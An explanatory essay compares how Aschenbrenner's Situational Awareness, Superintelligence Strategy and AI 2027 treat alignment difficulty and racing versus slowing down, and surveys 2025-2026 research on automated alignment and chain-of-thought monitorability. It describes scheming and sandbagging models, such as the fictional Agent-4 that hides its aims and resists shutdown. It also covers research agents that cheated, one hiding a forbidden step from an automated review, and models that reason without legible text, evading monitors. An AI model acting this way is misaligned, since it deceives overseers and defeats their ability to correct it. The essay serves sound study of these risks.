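# How assumptions about AI alignment difficulty shape proposals to race or slow down

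## What "alignment difficulty" means and why strategies depend on it

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend and stay within the limits they set. Many researchers now expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but they disagree about how hard alignment will be once systems are smarter than the people supervising them. This disagreement matters for policy because a government that expects alignment to take a few extra months has reason to stay ahead of its rivals and use its lead to finish that work, while one that expects it to take decades has much less to gain from building superintelligence first.

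Three works published between June 2024 and April 2025 shaped much of the debate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems, released the book-length essay series *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. Its main advice, which Aschenbrenner gives in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, is that the United States and its democratic allies should keep a healthy lead over China and give up part of it, if necessary, to get safety right. (The series also expects human-level AI by about 2027, and Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.)

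*Superintelligence Strategy*, a national security paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, appeared in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They advise states to deter one another from taking sole control of superintelligence, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and to strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI.

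In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". It is a forecast, and they write that it is not a recommendation, although they think slowing down is better than racing.

### Alignment, misalignment and loss of control

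Companies build modern AI systems by training large neural networks on text rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They then adjust each system, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the system's outputs and training strengthens whatever earned good ratings. A chatbot that refuses to give bioweapon instructions because of such training is a small example of alignment working. Aschenbrenner, in the chapter *Superalignment*, separates this technical ability to steer a system from the political question of which values to steer it toward. A company can know exactly what it wants from a system and still have no reliable way to get it or easy way to check whether it has. *AI 2027* points out that a developer can write down rules and train a system on them, but can then only watch whether the system seems to follow them so far.

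A misaligned system has goals or habits that differ from the intended ones. Aschenbrenner gives the example of an AI that a company trains, by long trial and error, to run a business and make money. Lying and fraud sometimes make money, so training will strengthen them unless the people rating the system notice and penalise them. The raters may not notice if the system is capable enough. Aschenbrenner imagines one that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, where a human rater would have no idea whether the code contained a back door.

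In adversarial misalignment, a system knowingly works against its developers and hides it. *AI 2027* shows how this differs from other misalignment through three fictional models built by a company called OpenBrain. Agent-2 is mostly aligned but tends to flatter. Agent-3 is misaligned but isn't plotting against anyone. It is honest only about things the training process could verify, and it does what looks good to OpenBrain's staff, which is often close to what they want. Agent-4 understands that its aims differ from the company's and schemes to achieve its own. Testing is much harder with a model like Agent-4, because a system that hides its aims has a reason to pass the tests.

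Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, for example because it has copied itself onto servers its developer cannot find. Writers use the term loosely, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects definitions that range from lost oversight to AI systems actively undermining human control. It also notes that the literature ties the idea closely to misalignment, even though people can lose control in other ways. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two such ways. Companies and armies might come to depend on automation so heavily that switching it off would ruin them, or a single person might deliberately release a dangerous system. In the case of dependence, every system could be doing what its owner intended. A chatbot that flatters its users, by contrast, is misaligned but still under control, because its developer can retrain it or turn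 it off.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Superalignment is the problem of aligning superintelligent AI systems, and nobody has solved it. Aschenbrenner compares humans supervising such systems to first graders overseeing people with several doctorates. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI's work on the problem, wrote that they had no way to steer a potentially superintelligent AI, because current techniques rely on humans being able to supervise it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes their statement in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. Aschenbrenner agrees that current techniques will not scale, but he calls the problem solvable.

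An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that occurs once AI systems do most AI research. The basic argument, which the mathematician I. J. Good gave in 1965, is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at all intellectual activities could design even better machines.

The modern version relies on the fact that software is easy to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, nominally the labour of a million researchers. They suppose an overall speedup of only ten times, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Aschenbrenner also arrives at a factor of ten in *From AGI to Superintelligence*. Better algorithms have been making AI more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. At ten times that pace, one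 year would bring five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. Aschenbrenner likens this to the scale-up from GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high school student.

A million times the labour would speed up progress only ten times, mostly because research needs experiments, and experiments need computer chips, which do not multiply when the researchers do. Ideas also get harder to find, and the last tenth of a researcher's job may take another year or two to automate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an explosion driven by better software alone, on existing hardware, which could be especially fast because it would not have to wait for factories. All of these speeds are guesses. *AI 2027* says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster.

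Alignment is difficult because developers are short of time. They might have less than a year between building AI systems that people can supervise and building ones that people can't.

### Four assumptions inside one word

"Alignment is difficult" can mean at least four things: that misalignment is likely by default, that fixing it would take a lot of time and work, that failure would go undetected until it was irreversible, or that a fix would reduce capability and so shorten the front-runner's lead. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present capability. People who agree on one of these four claims often disagree on the others.

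The likelihood by default concerns what happens if developers keep using present methods and take no special care. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2022 claim that, without specific countermeasures, the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI is likely to lead to loss of control. Aschenbrenner is less certain and allows that everything may be fine by default. In the second half of *Superalignment*, he draws some hope from the way trained models generalise, often doing what their trainers meant. For instance, training a model on human ratings of its English answers also tends to improve its behaviour in French. But this evidence comes from models that people can supervise, and Aschenbrenner warns against extending it to vastly superhuman ones.

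Views also differ on how much work alignment would take. Aschenbrenner mentions a delay of perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Leike and Sutskever asked for scientific breakthroughs, which nobody can schedule. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think a one-off solution exists. They liken controlling AI-run research to the open-ended work of steering a large institution that can drift from its mission.

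Another factor is whether there will be warning signs, meaning evidence of misalignment that appears before irreversible harm. Engineers usually learn from failures, which works as long as the early ones do little damage. Aschenbrenner fears that in a fast intelligence explosion the first notable safety failures might already be catastrophic, and Hendrycks and colleagues add that nobody can run repeated large-scale tests of its later stages without risking disaster. Much depends on the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before answering, which people can read. *AI 2027* says that misalignment will be much easier to notice if the systems that first automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, and that its story would then be more optimistic.

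AI 2027 estimates that a model that passed its internal states forward directly, instead of putting them into words, might transmit over 1,000 times more information from one step to the next. A developer who insists on reasoning in readable English could therefore be giving up a real advantage. Monitoring could also slow a developer down, since Aschenbrenner suggests that it might need as much computing power as the systems it watches, which would leave half for everything else. But some safety work helps a developer compete. By Aschenbrenner's account, safety researchers invented RLHF, which then did more than any other advance to make language models commercially successful. A front-runner would lose nothing by working on superalignment if it turns out to be as useful as RLHF, but if it uses up resources the way monitoring does, every precaution would let the rival catch up a little.

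Advisers who agree on the probability of misalignment can still recommend different strategies if they disagree about how hard it is to detect and fix. Suppose two advisers to the same government both put the chance of misalignment by default at 50 percent, and their country has a one-year lead. The first expects a fix to take three months and reduce performance only slightly, and expects the models' written reasoning to reveal any fault in time. This adviser will want to protect the lead and use a quarter of it for the fix. The second expects a fix to take ten years and the fault to stay hidden until nobody can switch the system off. A one-year lead is then nearly useless as a safety margin, so the natural advice is to stop.

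Strategies also depend on beliefs unrelated to alignment, such as whether a rival would keep to a treaty, whether inspectors could verify compliance, and whether superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. Someone may favour racing because they think alignment is easy, or because they think losing to the rival would be worse than a serious risk of losing control of AI.

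### Racing, deterring, slowing down and halting

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to reach superintelligence before a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues describe and reject two quite different forms of racing. In the hands-off form, the government imposes no safety tests on AI companies, lets them sell chips to any buyer and encourages them to publish their models for anyone to download. In the other, a single government project gathers the chips and the researchers in one place and aims for a monopoly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested such a "Manhattan Project".

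Deterring means threatening rival projects so that no state dares to seek sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat is sabotage, which would start with spying and hacking and could, in the extreme, extend to strikes on data centers. The reasoning, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, is that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, which endangers its rivals, or lose control of it, which endangers everyone.

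Slowing down means continuing development at a lower pace or with planned delays, so that safety work can catch up. A company can do this alone, and governments can do it by agreement. Halting means stopping development beyond some level of capability, either permanently or until there is strong evidence that going further is safe.

These strategies overlap in practice. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race and has argued publicly against an AI pause, but he might have the country slow down for six months along the way. A standoff under MAIM would probably postpone superintelligence, which amounts to a slowdown without a signed agreement.

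The strategies also depend on the four assumptions to different degrees. A lead kept in reserve for safety is useful only if someone notices a problem in time to fix it before the lead runs out. A slowdown is worthwhile if the extra months produce better methods. Halting appeals most to people who think no achievable lead would be long enough. Deterrence seems to depend least on assumptions about alignment, since other states would fear even a superintelligence that its owner controlled perfectly.

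### Where things stand in late 2026

AI does a growing share of AI research, so part of what these works forecast is already happening. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations, and that human staff may struggle to verify this oversight. It also describes AI behaviour that undermines control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing. One form is evaluation awareness, in which a model can tell that it is being tested and may conceal misalignment.

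Alignment methods and the other protections around them remain imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable and that tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in real use. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act on what is known now, they may choose ineffective or even harmful policies, but if they wait to learn more, they may leave society exposed.

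## Situational Awareness: a solvable problem that needs a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superalignment is solvable, but he expects that people will have to solve it during an intelligence explosion, when a few extra months could matter a great deal. Only a country well ahead of its rivals could take those months without falling behind. This need for a lead connects his technical views to his advice to win the race.

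His series runs to 165 pages, according to Fortune (2025), and he has since started a hedge fund. He takes misaligned superintelligence seriously, though he thinks it is probably not the biggest risk from AI.

### When human ratings stop working

RLHF depends on human ratings, and by 2024 AI companies were paying professional software engineers to rate code. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner notes that pay for rating had risen within a few years from a few dollars an hour to around $100 an hour for the hardest questions. He expects that soon even the best experts, given plenty of time, won't be able to judge what a system has produced.

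*Situational Awareness* sets a fairly modest goal for alignment. It calls for "side constraints", meaning rules that hold whatever task the system is doing, such as not lying, obeying the law and not copying itself out of its data center. RLHF works very well for adding these rules to systems whose behavior humans can understand, but nobody has a method that does the same for systems whose behavior humans can't understand.

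The danger comes mainly from long-horizon reinforcement learning, which trains a system to pursue a goal over a long time, as with the AI that learns fraud while running a business. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released alongside the series, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model trained only to predict text is not scheming against anyone. Misaligned long-term goals become possible once developers train for long-term planning. But automating AI research requires such planning, so a developer who wants an automated researcher can't avoid this training forever.

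### The plan to muddle through

Aschenbrenner's best guess is that developers will "muddle through" in two stages rather than find one neat solution. They would first align systems somewhat smarter than humans, mostly with methods developed from today's. Those systems would then do most of the research needed to align their far smarter successors.

Even the first AI systems that can automate AI research would be better than humans at many things, because AI abilities are uneven. A model just good enough at planning to replace a researcher may already write code and do mathematics better than any person. Still, Aschenbrenner compares supervising such a model to having a smart high school student supervise someone with a doctorate, which is much more manageable than having a first grader do it.

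Aschenbrenner lists several lines of research that might each close part of this gap. The simplest relies on work being easier to judge than to produce. He takes months or years to write a paper, but he can tell in a couple of hours whether someone else's is any good. A team of experts could therefore catch a lot of misbehaviour in a system slightly smarter than they are. This approach has limits, and he doubts that GPT-3 could reliably have caught a malicious GPT-4.

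Scalable oversight gives the human supervisor an AI assistant. Someone looking for a bug in a million lines of code will probably miss it, but can check line 394,894 if a second model, trained to criticise code, flags that line. Aschenbrenner expects this to help a lot when the difficulty is the quantity of output. He is less hopeful when a system produces ideas its supervisors don't understand, as if it had invented quantum physics and they knew only Newtonian physics.

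Aschenbrenner puts more hope in generalisation for problems beyond human understanding. People would train a system on easy problems, where they can judge its behaviour, and study how it behaves on hard ones. Training a model to be honest about simple matters might make it honest about complicated ones too. Aschenbrenner admits he may be biased, because he helped to introduce the approach at OpenAI. He and his colleagues couldn't test humans supervising a superhuman model, so they had a small model supervise a larger one and called the result weak-to-strong generalization. The larger model closed some of the performance gap between the two, but far from all of it.

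Interpretability means looking inside a model to see what it is doing. Aschenbrenner regards fully reverse-engineering a large network as a moonshot, perhaps as hard as reverse-engineering the human brain. He is more optimistic about searching for one thing at a time, for instance the internal activity that accompanies lying, which could give developers a sort of AI lie detector. (He worries in a footnote that many of these techniques need a supervisor who already knows the right answers.)

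Reading the chain of thought would be the easiest check, but it works only if the text stays legible and faithful to the reasoning that produces the answer. Training may let the text drift into a shorthand that people can't read, and models sometimes give a justification unrelated to how they reached their conclusion. Aschenbrenner thought that simple measurements and a few training rules could preserve both properties for a while, and that researchers badly underrated this work.

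Developers would also need to stress-test all of this, for example by planting a backdoor in a model and seeing whether safety training removes it. "Situational Awareness" mentions early experiments showing that planted behaviour could survive such training.

The second stage depends on automation, because Aschenbrenner sees no way for humans to align true superintelligence directly. If developers can trust their somewhat-superhuman systems, they will have millions of automated researchers to work on alignment. He wants AI companies to be willing to give alignment a large fraction of their computing power at that point. He also wants them to have extremely high confidence, before each further tenfold increase in effective scale, that their methods will still work at the larger scale.

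Aschenbrenner also wants protections that would make an alignment failure survivable, which he calls "superdefense". Developers would keep the computing cluster disconnected from outside networks and use weaker but more trusted models to monitor the stronger ones. They might also leave biology and chemistry out of the training data and put off long-horizon reinforcement learning for as long as possible. He concedes that a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any security scheme. The protections are meant to give developers some margin for error before AI reaches that level.

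### Less than a year to get it right

Given ten or twenty years, this plan might look like ordinary engineering. But Aschenbrenner worries that AI could go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. RLHF would go from working fine to breaking down completely, and the consequences of a failure would go from an embarrassing chatbot reply to a system that has escaped and is hacking the military. Developers would have little chance to learn from small failures, so he warns that the first notable ones might already be catastrophic.

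A decade or more of machine learning advances in that year could also produce an architecture that has little in common with the one developers had learned to supervise. Aschenbrenner thinks the final systems would almost certainly not reason in English. By then people would depend on the AI systems to tell them what was going on.

Aschenbrenner imagines a decision that a company might face during an intelligence explosion. The company has caught its model misbehaving in a test and adjusted the training until the behaviour went away. Its automated researchers report that the alignment metrics look good, but nobody at the company fully understands why or has a scientific reason to think it will last. Meanwhile, China has stolen the model and started an intelligence explosion of its own. Clear evidence of danger would at least give people a reason to stop, but Aschenbrenner said in the interview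 with Patel that many of the scariest scenarios are ones like this, where the evidence is ambiguous.

Aschenbrenner is "incredibly bullish" on the technical problem and sees easy gains everywhere in the field. He thinks the plan has a reasonable chance of mostly working for somewhat-superhuman systems. But he describes the intelligence explosion as terrifying and says in a footnote that muddling through is in some sense "a terrible plan". He concludes that "we're counting way too much on luck here." In mid-2024 he counted perhaps a few dozen serious researchers on the problem. He wrote that no AI company had shown much willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he wasn't sure anyone would notice if a model copied itself off a company's servers.

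### Two years or two months

In the chapter of Situational Awareness on competition with China, Aschenbrenner argues that getting through an intelligence explosion safely may well require the front-runner to slow down at critical moments. It might delay by six months, or move a large fraction of its computing power from making AI more capable to aligning it. A country can do this only if it is far enough ahead, so he wants the United States to build up a lead and "cash in" parts of it when safety requires.

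If the front-runner stops for six months while its rival carries on, a two-year lead shrinks to a still comfortable eighteen months, but a two-month lead becomes a four-month deficit. In the second case, the less cautious country reaches superintelligence first. Diverting computing power also erodes the lead, but more slowly. If it halves the front-runner's rate of progress, the rival gains a month every two months, so a two-month lead lasts four months.

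Aschenbrenner expects that with a lead of only two months, the United States would almost certainly race through the intelligence explosion with no margin for safety, because it would fear what China was about to do. He thinks even a narrow win might leave the world close to destroying itself. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop to check its alignment methods and stabilise relations with its rivals.

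A lead also has military value in his account. He compares a lead in superintelligence to the technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion. This creates some tension with the plan to use the lead for work on alignment. If a few months can decide who dominates the world, a government will find it very hard to spend six months on alignment, especially when the evidence of danger is unclear and a rival is clearly making progress.

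The lead could also disappear before anyone uses it. Aschenbrenner thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their key methods or the models themselves. After such a theft, caution in the United States would no longer protect anyone from a copy run carelessly elsewhere. A company whose American competitor is a few weeks behind faces the same problem on a smaller scale. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he points out that Western companies would have to coordinate before any of them could use the lead.

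He expects the US government to solve this by taking charge, and the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a national project by 2027 or 2028. This is mostly a prediction, but he also thinks it is the only sane option, because he doesn't trust start-ups or ordinary regulation to handle decisions that might change weekly. He isn't confident that a government project would be competent either.

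### Why he rejects a treaty

An international agreement to slow down could give everyone more time and make a national lead unnecessary, but Aschenbrenner calls the idea fanciful. He argues that governments would accept such a treaty only once they took superintelligence seriously, and by then they would also see that being a few months behind might mean being behind forever. Each side could gain a huge advantage by secretly starting a crash programme ("breakout"), and each would fear that the other was about to do so.

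He supports this with a comparison from nuclear arms control. The treaties of the 1980s were stable because the United States and the Soviet Union both kept thousands of warheads. A side that cheated by building more would still have faced destruction if it attacked. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because a country that secretly built a few could threaten everyone else. Rapid technical change has a similar effect, and he cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War as disarmament that reduced stability. He thinks AI would resemble these unstable cases.

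The strength of this argument depends on how far a cheater could get before the others noticed. Aschenbrenner expects the largest training clusters to need about 100 gigawatts, which he told Patel is over 20 percent of US electricity production. A cluster that size would be very hard to hide. But he also attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, which could eventually let a much smaller, better hidden cluster produce the same results. The case against a treaty is therefore weakest while dangerous AI still needs enormous data centers, and he doesn't say much about what inspectors could do in that period.

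Opinion has also moved at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner's former company. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published in September, the company's chief scientist called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. This suggests that people close to the technology no longer consider coordination unrealistic, though it doesn't answer the breakout argument.

Once it is clear that the United States will decisively win, Aschenbrenner wants it to offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety norms and a ban on building their own superintelligence, and in return the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the technology's peaceful benefits. His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear power and American military strength backed the rules.

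Aschenbrenner acknowledges that if a rival can see it is about to lose, it has a strong reason to attack the leader's data centers while it still can. He hopes the offer would prevent such an attack, but China would have to believe that a country about to gain complete dominance would keep its promises afterwards.

### How the research bets have fared

Weak-to-strong generalization has attracted a great deal of follow-up work. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarises the original result at OpenAI, which was that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels consistently did better than their teacher. Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

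(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible student's score − teacher's score)

If the weak teacher gets 60 percent of answers right, and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct answers, a student that reaches 70 percent has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a test of both this approach and automated alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. The nine copies recovered 97% in another five days, for about $18,000.

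Their methods transferred less well than one might expect from that number. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the second best made results worse on code. The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The agents also cheated. In one mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to pick it, ignoring the weak teacher. Anthropic disqualified such entries. It attributes the failure at full scale partly to using a simple scoring method and trying only one idea.

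In a larger study released in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For every fault, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents outdid 28 experienced safety researchers, though the humans each had at most eight hours and no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. Monitors flagged cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. In some of these, an agent hid a forbidden step so its method would pass an automated review.

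These results support Aschenbrenner's view. Automated alignment research exists, is cheap, and outperforms people on some problems. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already know how to measure, and they say that problems such as scalable oversight are harder to supervise. The weak-to-strong analogy is similarly limited, because the experimenters have the correct answers and can see when the student is wrong. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines what happens when a strong model is confidently wrong in its weak teacher's blind spots. Humans supervising a superintelligence would have no answer key with which to detect such errors.

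Readable reasoning has fared worse over the past year. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (July 2025) described it as a new but fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. As late as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* was reassuring, because a model that can't control what it writes while thinking will have trouble hiding a plan there.

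OpenAI then released Astra. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that the model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning without writing it out. Aschenbrenner had predicted something similar, but he hoped that the first systems able to automate AI research would still write out their reasoning. Safety researchers complained that Astra reasons less in visible text, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 warning.

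By November, OpenAI's researchers expected models to keep getting harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that several ordinary ways of improving a model also make it better at reasoning without writing anything down, or at controlling what it writes. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own tests. Its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the study,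 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Aschenbrenner's plan needed AI reasoning to stay readable through the first stage, while developers decided whether to trust their automated researchers, though he never claimed that it would last. That reasoning is now becoming harder to read just as automated researchers become useful.

### What if he is wrong about the difficulty?

Aschenbrenner argues that the automated researchers who speed up AI in general should also speed up alignment research. If alignment would otherwise take ten years and they made the research ten times faster, it would take one year, and a two-year lead would be enough. But he wonders whether alignment research would speed up as much as the rest of AI, since it has fewer clear measures of success and would have to compete for computing power. If automation only doubled its speed, the same work would take five years, which is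 longer than any lead he considers realistic.

In that case, Aschenbrenner's account of the problem would still be right. RLHF would still fail, and a fast intelligence explosion would be even more dangerous. But his advice wouldn't work, because a six-month delay would leave most of the work undone. There would still be a reason to want a democracy in the lead, but much less reason for anyone to build superintelligence first, since a system that its owner can't control is useless as a weapon or a safeguard. The treaty that he thinks unlikely would then be the main hope of getting enough time. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for a halt in his reply to the series.

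Automated research that looks convincing but is wrong is harder to deal with. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan much like Aschenbrenner's second stage, in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. The paper argues that even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming, the plan could lead a developer to release a dangerously misaligned system, confident that it was safe.

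One reason is that a developer can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it does. Researchers instead use substitutes such as honesty tests, and someone has to judge how much these prove. People are often bad at such judgements, so training agents on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each have a 30 percent chance of missing a scheming model. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if they all rest on one assumption that has a 30 percent chance of being false, the chance stays at 30 percent however many studies there are. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may have trouble identifying which ones.

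A lead does not help much when researchers wrongly believe they have solved alignment, which Bowkis and colleagues distinguish from finding no solution and knowing it. A front-runner that knew it had failed could wait and use its two-year lead, but one that thought it had succeeded would see no reason to wait and would go ahead without using any of it.

This doesn't show that automated alignment must fail. Bowkis and colleagues think the way forward is progress on generalisation and scalable oversight, both of which are on Aschenbrenner's list. He treats them as ways to get to the point where automated researchers can take over. But if Bowkis and colleagues are right, developers also need them to work on the hardest and vaguest research questions before handing over the work, which is much harder than helping a person find a bug in a million lines of code.

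If the lead turns out to be short, Aschenbrenner expects a reckless race. By mid-2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were roughly three to six months behind the leading American ones. This compares only released models, so the real lead could be longer, but on these figures a six-month delay would use up all of it. Some of the protections he proposes would still be worth having, such as better security and disconnected clusters. Otherwise he advises a government with a short lead to lengthen it, and he has no alternative plan for one that can't. A long lead also doesn't guarantee that whoever holds it will use it for safety.

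## AI 2027: misalignment that is suspected, disputed and then hidden

Aschenbrenner worried about a company that has ambiguous evidence that its own model is misaligned and a rival close behind. *AI 2027* builds its plot around that situation. In September 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4, its newest model, is working against it. The Chinese company DeepCent, which stole an earlier OpenBrain model in February, is only two months behind.

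In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team notices the misalignment the month it appears. A newspaper publishes the team's warning, and a committee debates the evidence and votes 6–4 to carry on. New evidence stops appearing only after Agent-5 replaces Agent-4. People often summarise this ending incorrectly, saying that nobody notices the misalignment until it is too late.

### Why the scenario expects misalignment

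OpenBrain first trains Agent-3 to be a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot, and this works. It then trains the model on long, difficult tasks and rewards success. Only a small part of the training is about honesty, and the graders can't tell an honest answer from one that merely looks honest, except on a narrow range of checkable questions. A model that makes a weak result look stronger will sometimes score higher than one that admits the result is weak.

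An appendix to *AI 2027* speculates about how this changes a model over time. Its idea of honesty may loosen until convenient phrasing no longer counts as lying. It may learn to put finishing the job ahead of telling the truth. Because information and resources help with almost any task, the model may start gathering them to be a better assistant and end up gathering them for their own sake.

Agent-3 has not plotted against anyone up to this point. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more training of the same kind, which leaves it with a complicated mix of drives that amount to doing AI research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. It treats OpenBrain's rules the way a chief executive might treat regulations that limit profit.

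OpenBrain also puts little effort into preventing this. In *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo (2025) supposes that about 95 percent of research effort and experimental computing power goes into making the models more capable. About ten experienced people inside the company's secret project work on how to align superhuman systems.

The supplement also discusses other possible outcomes. A model might follow the written rules its developers gave it, what they meant by those rules, or a distorted version of either. It might also pursue reward itself, or something that happened to go along with reward during training. Kokotajlo illustrates the last possibility with an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always near the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the network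 went past the cheese to the corner. Finding the cheese and going to the corner had earned the same reward in training, so training had not favoured the intended goal over the other.

The three people who worked on the scenario full time gave very different estimates for a model like Agent-3. Kokotajlo thought there was a 25 percent chance that the written rules would feature prominently in its goals, while Thomas Larsen said 5 percent and Eli Lifland 40 percent. For the developers' real intentions they gave 15, 30 and 40 percent. All three gave higher figures for goals that merely went along with reward: 50, 80 and 50 percent. (A model can have several goals at once, so the figures add up to more than 100.)

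Lifland has since acknowledged that the forecast of misalignment has little support. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, he said misalignment was the team's median view when it started, and that he is generally confused about how likely alignment is to go well. The team had numerical models for computing power and the speed of AI research, but none for alignment.

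### Circumstantial evidence and a 6–4 vote

Some of OpenBrain's evidence against Agent-4 comes from adding random noise to copies of the model, which should make them worse at everything. On some alignment tasks the noisy copies do better, as if Agent-4 had been holding back. Other evidence comes from probes, detectors trained to recognise the internal activity that goes with bad behaviour. They suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover even when its work gives it no reason to.

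The third is indirect. OpenBrain's researchers had earlier built misaligned models on purpose and found that their usual training didn't reliably remove or reveal the misalignment. Agent-4's good test results are therefore very weak evidence that it is aligned, though this doesn't show that it is misaligned.

All of this could have an innocent explanation. The probes give false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every alarm so far has been false. Some people at the company also argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 couldn't do much harm inside a secure data center with older models monitoring it.

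How much such evidence should change someone's estimate of misalignment depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose these alarms would go off for 90 percent of scheming models but also for 45 percent of harmless ones. A committee member who initially saw a 50 percent chance of misalignment should raise that estimate to 67 percent, while one who started at 10 percent should go up to only 18 percent. They may therefore vote differently even though both understood the memo.

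The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent model, even if the result is less capable. The company's leaders are interested but hesitate because of DeepCent. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives.

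Worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or gets a last-minute treaty. The chief executive, who is pretending to be neutral, suggests extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues at nearly full speed.

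The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other, 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The members have the same evidence in both, and the result changes because two of the ten vote differently.

### The race ending

OpenBrain applies quick fixes, including a change to the written rules and brief retraining, and the warning signs go away. Its leaders are happy to believe the problem has gone too. Retraining can remove the cause of bad behaviour or only the behaviour, and OpenBrain has no test to tell which has happened. In the story, Agent-4 is still as misaligned as before, but more careful.

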